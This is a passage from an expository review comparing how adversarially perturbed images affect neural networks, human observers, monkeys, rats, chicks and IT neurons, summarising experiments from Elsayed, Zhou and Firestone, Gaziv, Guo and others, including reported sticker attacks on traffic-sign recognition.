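In an image of four grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a change of size √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives a change of the same size.

The ℓ2 norm measures how far the numbers in an image have moved, which is different from how much the 
picture's appearance has changed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the largest possible change, from all black to all white, has a size of √150,528, or about 388. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of size 30 is small by comparison, and if it is spread evenly it alters each number by only about 8% of the full range. But turning a 17-by-17 square from black to white also has a size of about 30, as does drawing a white line one pixel wide and 300 pixels long across a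 black picture.

Other studies limit the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. Researchers usually give this limit on a scale from 0 to 255, where 32 means that no number changes by more than about 12.5% of the range.

### A brief view of cats altered towards dogs

Perturbations computed for one network often mislead others, and Elsayed's team tested whether they also mislead people. They computed each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also made the networks blur the outer parts of each image, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which was enough for people to notice.

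Thirty-eight people saw images for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), followed by 200 ms of masks, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Some cat images were unaltered, some had a perturbation meant to make networks answer "dog", and some had the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation changes the image just as much, but it altered the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

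People made more mistakes when the pattern was upright. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants, and puts the increase over the upside-down control at 4 to 9 percentage points. These were real errors, since the right answer was available, but they may not have been misperceptions. Someone who could not make out the animal would also choose "dog" half the time, and the pattern may have covered important details when upright but not when upside down.

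Hidden details can't easily explain the result of a second test by Elsayed and colleagues. They altered a picture of neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane, towards one of the two, and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. People's choices matched the perturbation significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance, so it must have carried some information about cats or dogs that people could use. But the test shows only a forced preference, because even a person who plainly saw an aeroplane had to choose one of the two answers.

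Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people resist these changes when they have time for recurrent processing. That would fit the idea that hurried people err like feedforward networks, but the experiment did not vary viewing time, and the evidence about unhurried viewing came from an email survey of 13 people. A short view also makes people less accurate, which makes any small influence on their answers easier to detect. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in altered images. The participants were wrong on 13.5% of images with the upright pattern and 8.9% of the controls. Unlimited time evidently did not remove the effect, though the researchers think part of it came from hidden details.

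### Guessing what a network would say

"Fooling images" are patterns made without starting from a photograph. They look meaningless to people, but a network confidently labels them as familiar objects. For example, a network labels one set of hatched red lines a baseball.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 such patterns, told them that a machine had recognised an object in each, and asked them to "think like a machine" and pick its label. Given AlexNet's label and a random alternative, people picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. Further experiments used more labels or other kinds of altered image, and in each, most people agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine judgements of these images are "robustly related".

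In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected to how an earlier study measured agreement between people and a network. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, so random guessing would give one match on average. The study counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. By this rule 88% of participants agreed, but about 45% would have done so by guessing at random. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of this experiment matched the network on half or more of the images. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

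| Images | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's first and second choices | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured dots like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
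| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

When people had 48 labels to choose from, a few images accounted for most of their agreement with the network. One of these images looked like a chain-link fence, which was the label the network had given it. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from colours and simple shapes. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. The researchers replaced the random alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain a glowing curve. Over ten such images, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with the competing ones (chance was 25%). The network, choosing among all 1,000 categories, was more than 99% confident in its label.

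The choice of images mattered just as much. Each label had several fooling images, and when the researchers replaced the most convincing ones with the least convincing, people's agreement with the network fell from well above chance to below it. The network was equally confident about both sets. For new static-like images computed to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, people's agreement was at chance. When people chose among competing labels for patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike, they agreed with the networks less often than chance.

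The reply shows that people can agree with a network more often than chance by eliminating absurd answers, which requires very little in common with the network. It does not overturn the original finding that people can often beat chance. The critics also chose the competing labels by eye for their resemblance to the image, which favours their case to some extent.

None of these results shows that people misperceived the images, either. People were mostly predicting a machine's answer, and even those whom Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" had to pick one of the 48 labels. With the digits, participants were asked which number they would have chosen if their first impression were not allowed, so those who answered "5" had already seen the 6.

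### Which omelette looks more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for smaller influences on people who had unlimited time. They showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given category. For example, both copies might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 255-point scale, compared with 32 in the earlier study.

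Almost 400 people took part in each of three versions of this experiment. In the version with two competing targets, they chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 55% to 57% of the time, averaged over all four perturbation sizes, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the smallest perturbation, of size 2, they chose it 52% of the time. A network not used to make the images chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time.

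In this version, people's choices from the same pair shifted depending on whether they had to find the more catlike copy or the more trucklike one. This also rules out some explanations, such as one copy merely looking sharper or less damaged, because people would then have favoured that copy whatever the question.

The effect is a preference that people show when forced to choose. When they had to name a single altered image, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16. They recognized the omelette, and the perturbation only influenced a choice for which the omelette gave them no basis. People and networks are both sensitive to the pattern, but it overrides the rest of the picture only for networks.

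Veerabadran and colleagues also showed people one copy of an image altered with a convolutional network and another altered with a vision transformer. People more often chose the transformer's copy as the better likeness. The transformer's changes tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's preferences were weakly related to how much edge a pattern contained. Because the transformer's design is the less brainlike of the two, the researchers attribute the shared sensitivity to regularities in natural images that both people and networks have learned, rather than to similar design.

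### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

These perturbations all came mainly from ordinary networks. In adversarial training, a program computes a small change to an image that would mislead the network at each step, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. It then takes a larger change to mislead the network.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared animal photographs altered using an ordinary ResNet-50 with ones altered using three adversarially trained versions of it. In an online experiment with 119 people, each image appeared for 200 ms with no mask. Participants then had unlimited time to choose among nine categories, including dog, frog, bird and crab.

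Changes computed with the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, even at a size of 30. Changes of the same size computed with a network trained on adversarial changes of size 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. People were still less sensitive than the networks, and needed a change about twice as large to be misled as often as a second copy of the adversarially trained network was.

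The amount of change can't explain this result. The researchers estimate that random noise of size 30 does not stop people recognising an object. They also moved a photograph the same distance toward a real photograph of the target animal, which had no noticeable effect. This is not very surprising, since 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and the result is a dog with a faint image of a frog over it. The network's changes covered the same distance but altered the features that matter most. Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes".

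Viewing times between 100 and 800 ms made little difference, so the effect is not limited to brief viewing. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested that theirs was. The two studies seem to disagree about ordinary networks, but Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks together, showed the images briefly with a mask, and allowed only two answers, all of which make a weak influence easier to detect.

People in this experiment could choose the original category but mostly did not. They also tended to choose the particular animal that the network had aimed for, which guessing can't explain. This is much stronger evidence that people saw something else than a preference between two images of omelettes. Researchers have since tested the effect of similar changes on neurons in monkeys, in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025).

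### Whether a changed answer is a mistake

If nearly everyone says that an altered photograph of a dog shows a frog, it may now show a frog. A skilled retoucher could make the same change by hand, and nobody would say that viewers who saw a frog had misperceived the image.

Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They count an answer as wrong if it differs from what people called the original photograph, and they assume that a small change to the image doesn't change the true category. They justify this assumption on the grounds that people who look for as long as they like still generally name the original animal. By that standard, a person who says "dog" after a brief look has made a mistake, because they would change their answer after a longer look.

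The justification is much weaker for the images with changes of size 30. People gave the new answer after 800 ms too, and they had unlimited time to choose a button. Their answers still differ from the original label, but Gaziv and colleagues have not shown that people would return to that label after a longer look. The small size of the changes does not show that the new answers are wrong either, since a line 300 pixels long can be enough to draw a face.

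The original label also causes trouble in the opposite case, where the object becomes unrecognisable but the network's answer stays the same. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes to small photographs to produce this effect. The photographs became coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. A second network, not used to make the images, gave that label for only 48.5% of them. Five people also did much worse than the first network, though five is too few for a reliable figure. Borji counts the first network's answers as correct, but it is odd to call "horse" correct if nobody can still see a horse in the picture.

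Many of the strongly altered dogs had arguably become partly frogs, so calling them frogs was not clearly an error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that people and networks make the same mistakes. It does provide some evidence that their responses have shared causes, because an adversarially trained network could find the few changes that make people see a different animal, and an ordinary network could not. Whichever label counts as correct, the two kinds of network differ in how well their representation of a frog matches ours.

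Standard and adversarially trained networks also differ as models of brain activity. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used both kinds of network to predict brain-scan responses in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, then computed tiny image changes to alter those predictions. Only the changes computed with adversarially trained networks followed the areas' known preferences. The study tested models of brain activity, not what people reported seeing.

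### Images that divide networks or people

Researchers can avoid deciding which answer is right by asking only whether networks and people agree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this with four of the best adversarially trained networks. They used an image generator to make pictures that two networks would confidently label differently, for example as a lion and as a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

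| Compared with one person's answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The two networks that the picture was designed to divide | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks on pictures designed to divide others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other adversarially trained networks, on average | 67.3% |
| Another person, on average | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

The test's design forces the four scores in the top row to average about 50%, because on every picture one of the two networks must match a person's answer and the other must not. That average therefore doesn't count against the networks. One network could still have matched people's answers nearly every time. In a simulation where people's answers followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5–87.9%. The scores do show that none of the four networks was consistently humanlike.

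The 17 other networks provide a fairer comparison, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the pictures. These networks agreed with people more often than expected by chance, but 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. Networks that resisted perturbations better did not agree with people more often.

This limits what the animal experiment can tell us, but does not contradict it. An adversarially trained network may respond to many of the features that make people see a dog as a frog, yet place the boundary between the two elsewhere. Its training keeps its answers stable near real photographs, and the generated pictures could lie much further away. Reznik and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist changes with a small ℓ∞ norm, while the strongest effects on people came from networks trained with the ℓ2 norm. Gaziv and colleagues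 had already found that ℓ∞ training produced a significantly weaker effect. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment exactly with other kinds of network.

People can also disagree about images near a network's category boundaries. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated almost 20,000 handwritten digits that lay between two categories for a network, or that two networks classified differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. They analysed the answers of 246 people, who could pick any digit from 0 to 9. People disagreed about more than half of the images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

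People and networks find some of the same digits ambiguous, but they agree only loosely. One network's uncertainty about an image barely correlated (0.08) with how much people disagreed about it. After the network trained on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. It makes little sense to call any of these answers an error, because no writer intended a particular digit, such as a 3 or a 7.

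### Stickers on stop signs

A road sign's meaning doesn't depend on what anyone calls it, so a stop sign with stickers on it still means stop. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) showed that a few black and white stickers, designed to look like graffiti, could make a network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers work on a real object in front of a camera, as do the printed spectacle frames that made a network mistake a man for Milla Jovovich.

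*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that such stickers are large and fully visible, unlike the faint patterns that perturbations are best known for. They also don't mislead every system. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two common detectors (programs that find objects in a whole scene) still found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

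Attacks on production cars have mostly failed to hide real signs but have often made the cars report false ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect. One reason may be that these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the stickers must therefore work throughout the approach, but to make the car report a false sign, they need to work only once. Consistent with this, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate in making production cars display a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing.

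Much less is known about how the signs affect people. In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) asked 100 car owners how strongly they agreed that a picture showed a stop sign. The owners agreed less when the sign had been altered. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues asked 230 people to rate how well they and an AI system could recognise 11 types of sign. Participants rated themselves higher than the AI, but still overestimated how well it would recognise the altered signs.

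Both studies collected ratings from people with no time limit, so they don't show how often a driver would misread an altered sign at a glance. An experiment that gave people a brief, masked view of the signs, with the same stickers in other positions as a control, could show whether people make more mistakes on the altered signs and whether they make the same mistakes as the network. A driver who missed the word "stop" because a sticker covered it would have failed for a different reason from a network that classified the sign as "45".

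## Comparisons with monkeys, rodents and other animals

Researchers can control an animal's experience in ways they can't control a person's. A newly hatched chick can grow up seeing only one object, and a laboratory monkey learns to recognize objects without reading captions. Researchers can also use electrodes to record how neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex respond when an image changes slightly. Animals can help explain human errors too. If monkeys struggle with the same images as people and equally accurate networks don't, the images alone don't explain the difficulty.

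### Macaques and people on the same images

Rajalingham, Schmidt and DiCarlo (2015), in *Comparison of Object Recognition Behavior in Human and Monkey*, tested two macaques on 24 kinds of object. Each computer-generated picture showed an object at a random size, position and angle on an unrelated background. The picture appeared for 100 ms, and the monkey then chose between two objects. The monkeys learned each new object within a few days and became about as accurate as people doing the same task online. They also confused the same pairs of objects as people did, and their pattern of confusions matched the combined pattern of 605 people as closely as an individual person's did.

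The follow-up, *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018), compared five macaques with 1,472 people. It is the source of Wardle and Baker's example of networks that confuse the same objects as people but make errors on different images. For each of 240 images, the researchers calculated d′, which here measures how well observers told the object from the alternatives, and subtracted the average for all images of the same object. The result shows, for example, whether one picture of a camel is harder to recognize than other pictures of camels.

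They correlated these values between groups and corrected for noise in the data:

corrected correlation = r(A, B) / √(r(A, A) × r(B, B))

Here r(A, B) is the correlation between groups A and B, and r(A, A) is the correlation between two halves of group A's trials. If two groups correlate at 0.6 and their split-half correlations are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is 0.6/√(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.71. A perfect model of people would score 1 even though people sometimes guess.

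| Compared with the main group of people | Pairs of objects | Single images |
|---|---|---|
| Five other people | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Five macaques | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3, the most humanlike network | above 0.8 | 0.62 |

Networks' errors matched people's at least as well as monkeys' did when compared by pairs of objects, but clearly less well when compared by single images. The networks differed from people in much the same ways, even when their designs were very different. The monkeys' differences from people overlapped less with the networks', especially on the images people found hardest. Rajalingham and colleagues gave Inception-v3 images that were sharpest in the centre, as human vision is, and also trained it on pictures like those in the test. Neither change made it significantly more humanlike.

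Among the early networks tested, the more accurate ones matched people better on individual images, but Linsley and colleagues later found that this trend had stopped.

These correlations can't be compared directly with κ. They measure whether two groups find the same images hard over many trials, so individual lucky guesses have little effect on them. κ compares right and wrong answers one at a time, and guessing lowers it.

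### Marmosets

Marmosets are much smaller monkeys than macaques, with brains of about 8 grams, and are more distantly related to people. In *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques and humans*, Kell, Bokor and colleagues (2022) tested five marmosets on 400 images of the same kind, using four objects. The marmosets were right 80% of the time and people 94%. The table shows how strongly the difficulty of individual images correlated between groups.

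| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.88 |
| Marmosets and macaques | 0.80 |
| Macaques and people | 0.77 |
| Marmosets and people | 0.73 |
| AlexNet and people | 0.52 |

The networks in this experiment were about as accurate as the marmosets, so accuracy can't explain why the marmosets' errors were more like people's. Some images being harder for any observer can't explain this either. Kell and colleagues suggest that primate brains share ways of processing images that these networks lack. The result is good evidence that people's and marmosets' errors have shared causes, but it doesn't identify them.

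The resemblance is weaker for faces. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.23 across 302 images. The correlation was 0.38 for upright faces lit from above, and close to zero for upside-down faces lit from above, where the shadows fall in unfamiliar places.

### Categories that monkeys can learn

Telling a camel from a wrench requires little more than knowing what each looks like. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three macaques on more abstract rules. The monkeys dragged each picture to one of two boxes, using rewards to work out which box was correct. They learned to separate animate from inanimate things within a few days, reaching about 90% correct. Their mistakes included a coiled snake and a roast chicken;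 the researchers had classed the chicken as inanimate.

The macaques had to be tested on new images because several rules can fit the same examples. Wang's commentary on the experiment, *Visual Categorization*, gives the example of a learner rewarded for putting a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be "bird or fish" or "flies or swims", and only a new case, such as a penguin, shows which one the learner has inferred. The macaques did well on thousands of new images, including images of kinds of object absent from their training. When the researchers sorted objects into two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did worse on new images.

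The monkeys could also separate mammals from reptiles and amphibians, natural things from manufactured ones, and objects that are large in real life from small ones. But they scored only 46–64% at sorting things associated with fire from things associated with water, and performed at chance when separating Western cultural objects from Eastern ones, such as Easter eggs from mooncakes. Networks trained only on images also did poorly on these two tasks. CLIP did better, and people were nearly perfect.

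Across all the rules, the monkeys' results were closest to those of networks trained without language, while people's results were closest to those of CLIP and SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which monkeys resembled people more than networks did, because those experiments measured only which pictures of an object were hard to recognise. This one also measured which rules the observers could learn. The monkeys and the image-trained networks both did poorly on the same two rules, which probably explains part of their similarity.

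CLIP and SigLIP2 also learned from far more images than most of the other networks, so language may not be the only reason they resembled people. Zhang and colleagues used both accuracy and response time to compare how hard each image was for monkeys and people, on six of the rules the monkeys learned. The correlations were moderate, at 0.30 to 0.43.

### Texture and scene context in monkeys

Macaques appear to rely on shape less consistently than people do. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between pairs of objects, then showed them images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The monkeys were right on 80–89% of trials when shape and texture agreed, but chose "elephant" only 14% of the time when an elephant's shape had the texture of a chair. Other combinations misled them less, whereas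 people nearly always choose the shape. A preference for texture evidently isn't unique to networks, but these results come from a short conference abstract about two animals, so the size of the difference between monkeys and people is uncertain.

Monkeys and people may also use scenes differently. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* (2015) reports that the match between an object and its background affected monkeys and people differently. The monkeys had always lived in captivity and had little chance to learn which things occur together outdoors. The difference may therefore come from their experience rather than their visual system.

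Simple differences between photographs can't explain all of a monkey's success at picking out the ones with animals. Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011), in *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*, gave all their photographs the same balance of coarse and fine detail, since differences in that balance might have revealed which ones contained animals. One macaque still moved its eyes to the picture with an animal in 67.5% of trials with new images.

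### Rats

Rats can recognise objects, but their errors look much less like ours. On a simple test with two computer-drawn objects on black backgrounds, Kell and colleagues found that marmosets were right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for rats in an earlier experiment. The marmosets did equally well with new sizes and angles, while the rats did far worse. The test wasn't very demanding, since a simple classifier working directly from the pixels scored 97.5%.

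Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) devised a harder test in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*. Eleven rats and 45 people learned to tell a concave shape with three spheres in a row from a convex one with the spheres out of line. Both groups then saw the shapes rotated, moved, resized or lit differently. People averaged 94% correct and rats 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

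The difficulty of each pair of images correlated at only 0.18 between rats and people. Noise in the data limited the correlation to at most about 0.60, so the corrected value would be about 0.30. That is well below the 0.77 for macaques, although the tests used different images.

The researchers also used a convolutional network to find out what made pairs hard. They picked some pairs that the network's early layers separated better than its later layers, and others that the later layers separated better. Rats did better on the first kind (65% against 56%), and people did slightly better on the second. Differences in brightness also predicted some of the rats' results. Rats seem to rely more on simple features of an image, which would explain why turning or resizing an object confuses them.

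### Newly hatched chicks

Chicks soon treat the first conspicuous moving object they see as a parent and stay close to it, so researchers can test recognition without using food to train the chicks. In 2013 Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning through a narrow range of angles. In their second week, the chicks could approach either that object, shown from a new angle, or an unfamiliar one. They usually chose the familiar object.

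A chick that sees only one object still sees it a great many times, from slightly different positions, so counting objects underestimates its visual experience. In 2021 Donsuk Lee and colleagues simulated the chamber in a video game engine and trained convolutional networks on the images that a chick moving around in it would receive. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, so chicks may not need far less training than networks. Counting objects may also underestimate the visual experience of the children who beat networks trained on 1.3 million photographs. The chick experiments compared success, however, and don't show whether chicks and networks find the same views confusing.

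### Mimics and supernormal stimuli

Some animals survive because others misidentify them. Many hoverflies are harmless but have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps often leave them alone. In 1993 Winand Dittrich and colleagues trained pigeons to tell photographs of wasps from photographs of ordinary flies, then showed them hoverflies. The pigeons treated two common species as very wasplike, although people consider them poor mimics. A mimic that people find unconvincing may therefore still deceive the predators it evolved to avoid.

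Avoiding a harmless fly can also be a sensible mistake. Suppose that eating a fly is worth 1 unit to a bird and attacking a wasp costs it 9. If p is the chance that the insect is a wasp, attacking is worthwhile on average only if:

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 9

This is true only when p is below 10%, so a bird that follows this rule will reject an insect that is 80% likely to be a fly. Its behaviour depends on how harmful an error would be as well as how much the insect looks like a wasp, just as a border officer's decision may depend on how harmful it would be to let an impostor through.

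Other errors arise when an artificial object exaggerates the features that an animal responds to. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to beg for food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and bumpy surface resembled those of a female's wing cases.

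These cases resemble the fooling images made for networks, because a few strong features produce the response while the rest of the object is missing. But a peck doesn't show that a chick mistakes the rod for its parent. The chick may peck at moving red things by reflex, without identifying the object.

### Training, eyesight and reward

In Rajalingham's experiments, the macaques had been trained on other pictures of the same objects, and they got juice for right answers and had to wait a few seconds after wrong ones. The people tested had no such training or feedback. These differences could make the two species look less alike than they are, or more alike if the rewards taught the monkeys to group objects as people do.

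Practice during the test made little difference. The monkeys improved by about four percentage points, but mostly kept finding the same images hard. Five people who each did about 53,000 trials still matched the main group of people at 0.96. Neither result rules out an effect of the monkeys' earlier training. The networks also had some preparation for the task, since the researchers retrained their final layer to name the 24 objects.

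Differences in eyesight matter most when comparing people with rats. People can see stripes as fine as about 60 stripe pairs per degree of the visual field, marmosets about 30, and rats about 1. Showing rats larger pictures helps, but it can't guarantee that they receive the same information as people. Marmosets matched people slightly better with smaller pictures (a correlation of 0.71) than with pictures twice as wide (0.65), so picture size was probably not critical for them. Marmosets also saw each picture for 250 ms, compared with 50 ms for people, so less viewing time doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

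Animals also lose interest, get distracted or press the wrong side. If an animal guesses between two answers on a share L of trials and is otherwise always right, its accuracy is:

accuracy = 1 − L/2

Rats scored 85% on the view they had practised most, and marmosets scored 95%. If both always recognised that view when they were paying attention, rats guessed on 30% of trials and marmosets on 10%. Inattention could therefore explain some of the gap, but not why rats did so much worse when the object was turned or resized. Such lapses reduce accuracy on every image and lower κ. They affect the corrected correlations much less, because an animal that is distracted at random still does worse on images it finds hard.

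### How small a change affects IT neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested researchers' long-held assumption that IT neurons would hardly respond to the tiny perturbations that mislead networks. They recorded from 21 IT sites in one macaque, with each electrode picking up several nearby neurons. The monkey saw each image for 100 ms, and the researchers counted the electrical signals between 70 and 170 ms after it appeared.

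They defined a site's sensitivity to changes of up to size ε as:

sensitivity = average over images of [max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|] / σ, where the size of δ is at most ε

Here r(x) is the site's response to the original image x, and r(x + δ) is its response after the change δ. The maximum is over all changes whose ℓ2 norm is within the size limit. The standard deviation σ measures how much the site's response normally varies between photographs. Dividing by σ puts neurons and network units on the same scale. If a site's standard deviation is 40 signals per second and the largest change in its response to an image is 60, its sensitivity for that image is 1.5.

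Nobody can calculate the best perturbation for a neuron directly, so the researchers built a model of the 21 sites and improved it over six days:

1. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and connected it to 21 outputs, one for each site.
2. They calculated perturbations that should raise or lower each output as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered images and recorded the real responses.
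4. They retrained the model on those responses, then repeated the process with new images the next day.

The perturbations became more effective as the model improved. At size 1, their effect was 2.7 times as large on the sixth day as on the second.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two adversarially trained networks. The second result was surprising because engineers usually treat primate vision as the standard of robustness that networks have yet to reach.

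The sites responded to changes of size 1, which is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white (1.73). Changes averaging about size 4 made a picture from a site's least favoured category produce as strong a response as one from its favourite category. At size 10, responses averaged 310 signals per second, compared with 216 for favourite categories. Guo and colleagues call these altered pictures "super-stimuli". Unlike Tinbergen's rod, they usually showed no obvious exaggeration of what the neurons normally preferred.

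### Why the figure is a lower bound

The measured sensitivity of the IT sites is a lower bound. Sensitivity is defined as the largest effect of any allowed change, but the researchers could test only changes chosen by an imperfect model, and a better model might find changes with larger effects. For the networks, they could calculate how every pixel affected each unit and repeat the search from 100 starting points, so those estimates are probably much closer to the true maximum.

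A neuron's response varies even when the same image appears twice, so averaging the size of every difference would overstate sensitivity. The researchers instead counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the model had predicted and negative if it went the other way, so random changes tend to cancel out.

A better search could only make the IT sites look more sensitive. That would strengthen the finding that they are no more robust than adversarially trained units, but weaken the finding that they are ten times less sensitive than ordinary units. The experiment also used only one monkey, so another animal's neurons might give different figures.

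### Fragile neurons and stable recognition

People barely noticed the smallest perturbations. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two images in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. With perturbations of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 97% of the time when the two images were entirely different, so they were paying attention. However, the perturbations were designed for a monkey's neurons, and ones designed for the participants' own neurons might be easier to notice.

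One reason for the gap may be that recognition depends on many neurons at once, so a small shift across many sites can matter more than a large shift in one. Suppose a later brain area averages 100 IT sites, each of which normally varies by 1 unit, independently of the others. The average then normally varies by 1/√100, or 0.1 units. A perturbation that shifts one site by 1.5 units moves the average by only 0.015 units, or 15% of its normal variation. A perturbation that shifts all 100 sites by 0.15 units in the same direction moves the average by 0.15 units, or 150%.

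A change to an image can also affect neurons without affecting the decision. One neuron's response may rise while another's falls, so that the two cancel out, or the neurons may carry information that doesn't help to tell a dog from a frog. Later brain areas might also correct errors in IT. Guo and colleagues raise another possibility, that primate behaviour is less robust than it seems and nobody has yet found the right perturbations. Gaziv's altered dog images support this to some extent, but those changes were much larger, at size 30.

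Researchers can now alter photographs to change neural activity at several sites in a chosen pattern. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* describes six experiments on three monkeys, typically with about ten sites each in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The researchers recorded responses to ordinary photographs on one day, fitted a network to them overnight and showed altered photographs the next day. They could raise the activity of one site while largely sparing the others, or raise several together. On average, the intended change was 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The alterations were nearly invisible, and the experiments didn't test whether they changed what the monkeys perceived.

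Some changes in IT do affect behaviour. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, passed small electric currents through electrodes in the IT of two macaques while the animals chose which of two pictures matched an image. A network whose units lay on a simulated sheet of cortex helped the researchers choose where to stimulate and which images to show. Its predictions correlated with the shifts in the monkeys' choices (r = 0.53) but overestimated their size. In a second experiment, stimulation moved one monkey's choices in the intended direction. The researchers could not repeat the test in the other monkey because its signals had become too poor.

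Electric current activates many neighbouring neurons at once, which may be why it affected behaviour. That result doesn't show that a barely visible change to an image could do the same. To test this, researchers would need to alter images so that they shift the activity of many IT neurons in the direction a decision depends on, while recording the monkey's choices.

### Faces that mislead monkey neurons and people

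Larger changes to an image can affect both neurons and people. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and patterns of noise to look like faces. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques and trained a classifier to identify from their activity which kind of image the monkey was seeing. People had plenty of time to judge the same images.

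The hardest change to produce was from human to monkey. The method that misled people most often used a network fitted to one monkey's neurons, and with the largest alterations tested, it led people to call 64% of the human faces monkeys. The classifier based on the monkeys' neural activity was misled less often, at most 21% of the time. But images that misled people more also tended to mislead the classifier more, and this correlation was about as strong as the variation between individuals allowed. Perturbations computed to fool ordinary networks had almost no effect on people or the classifier.

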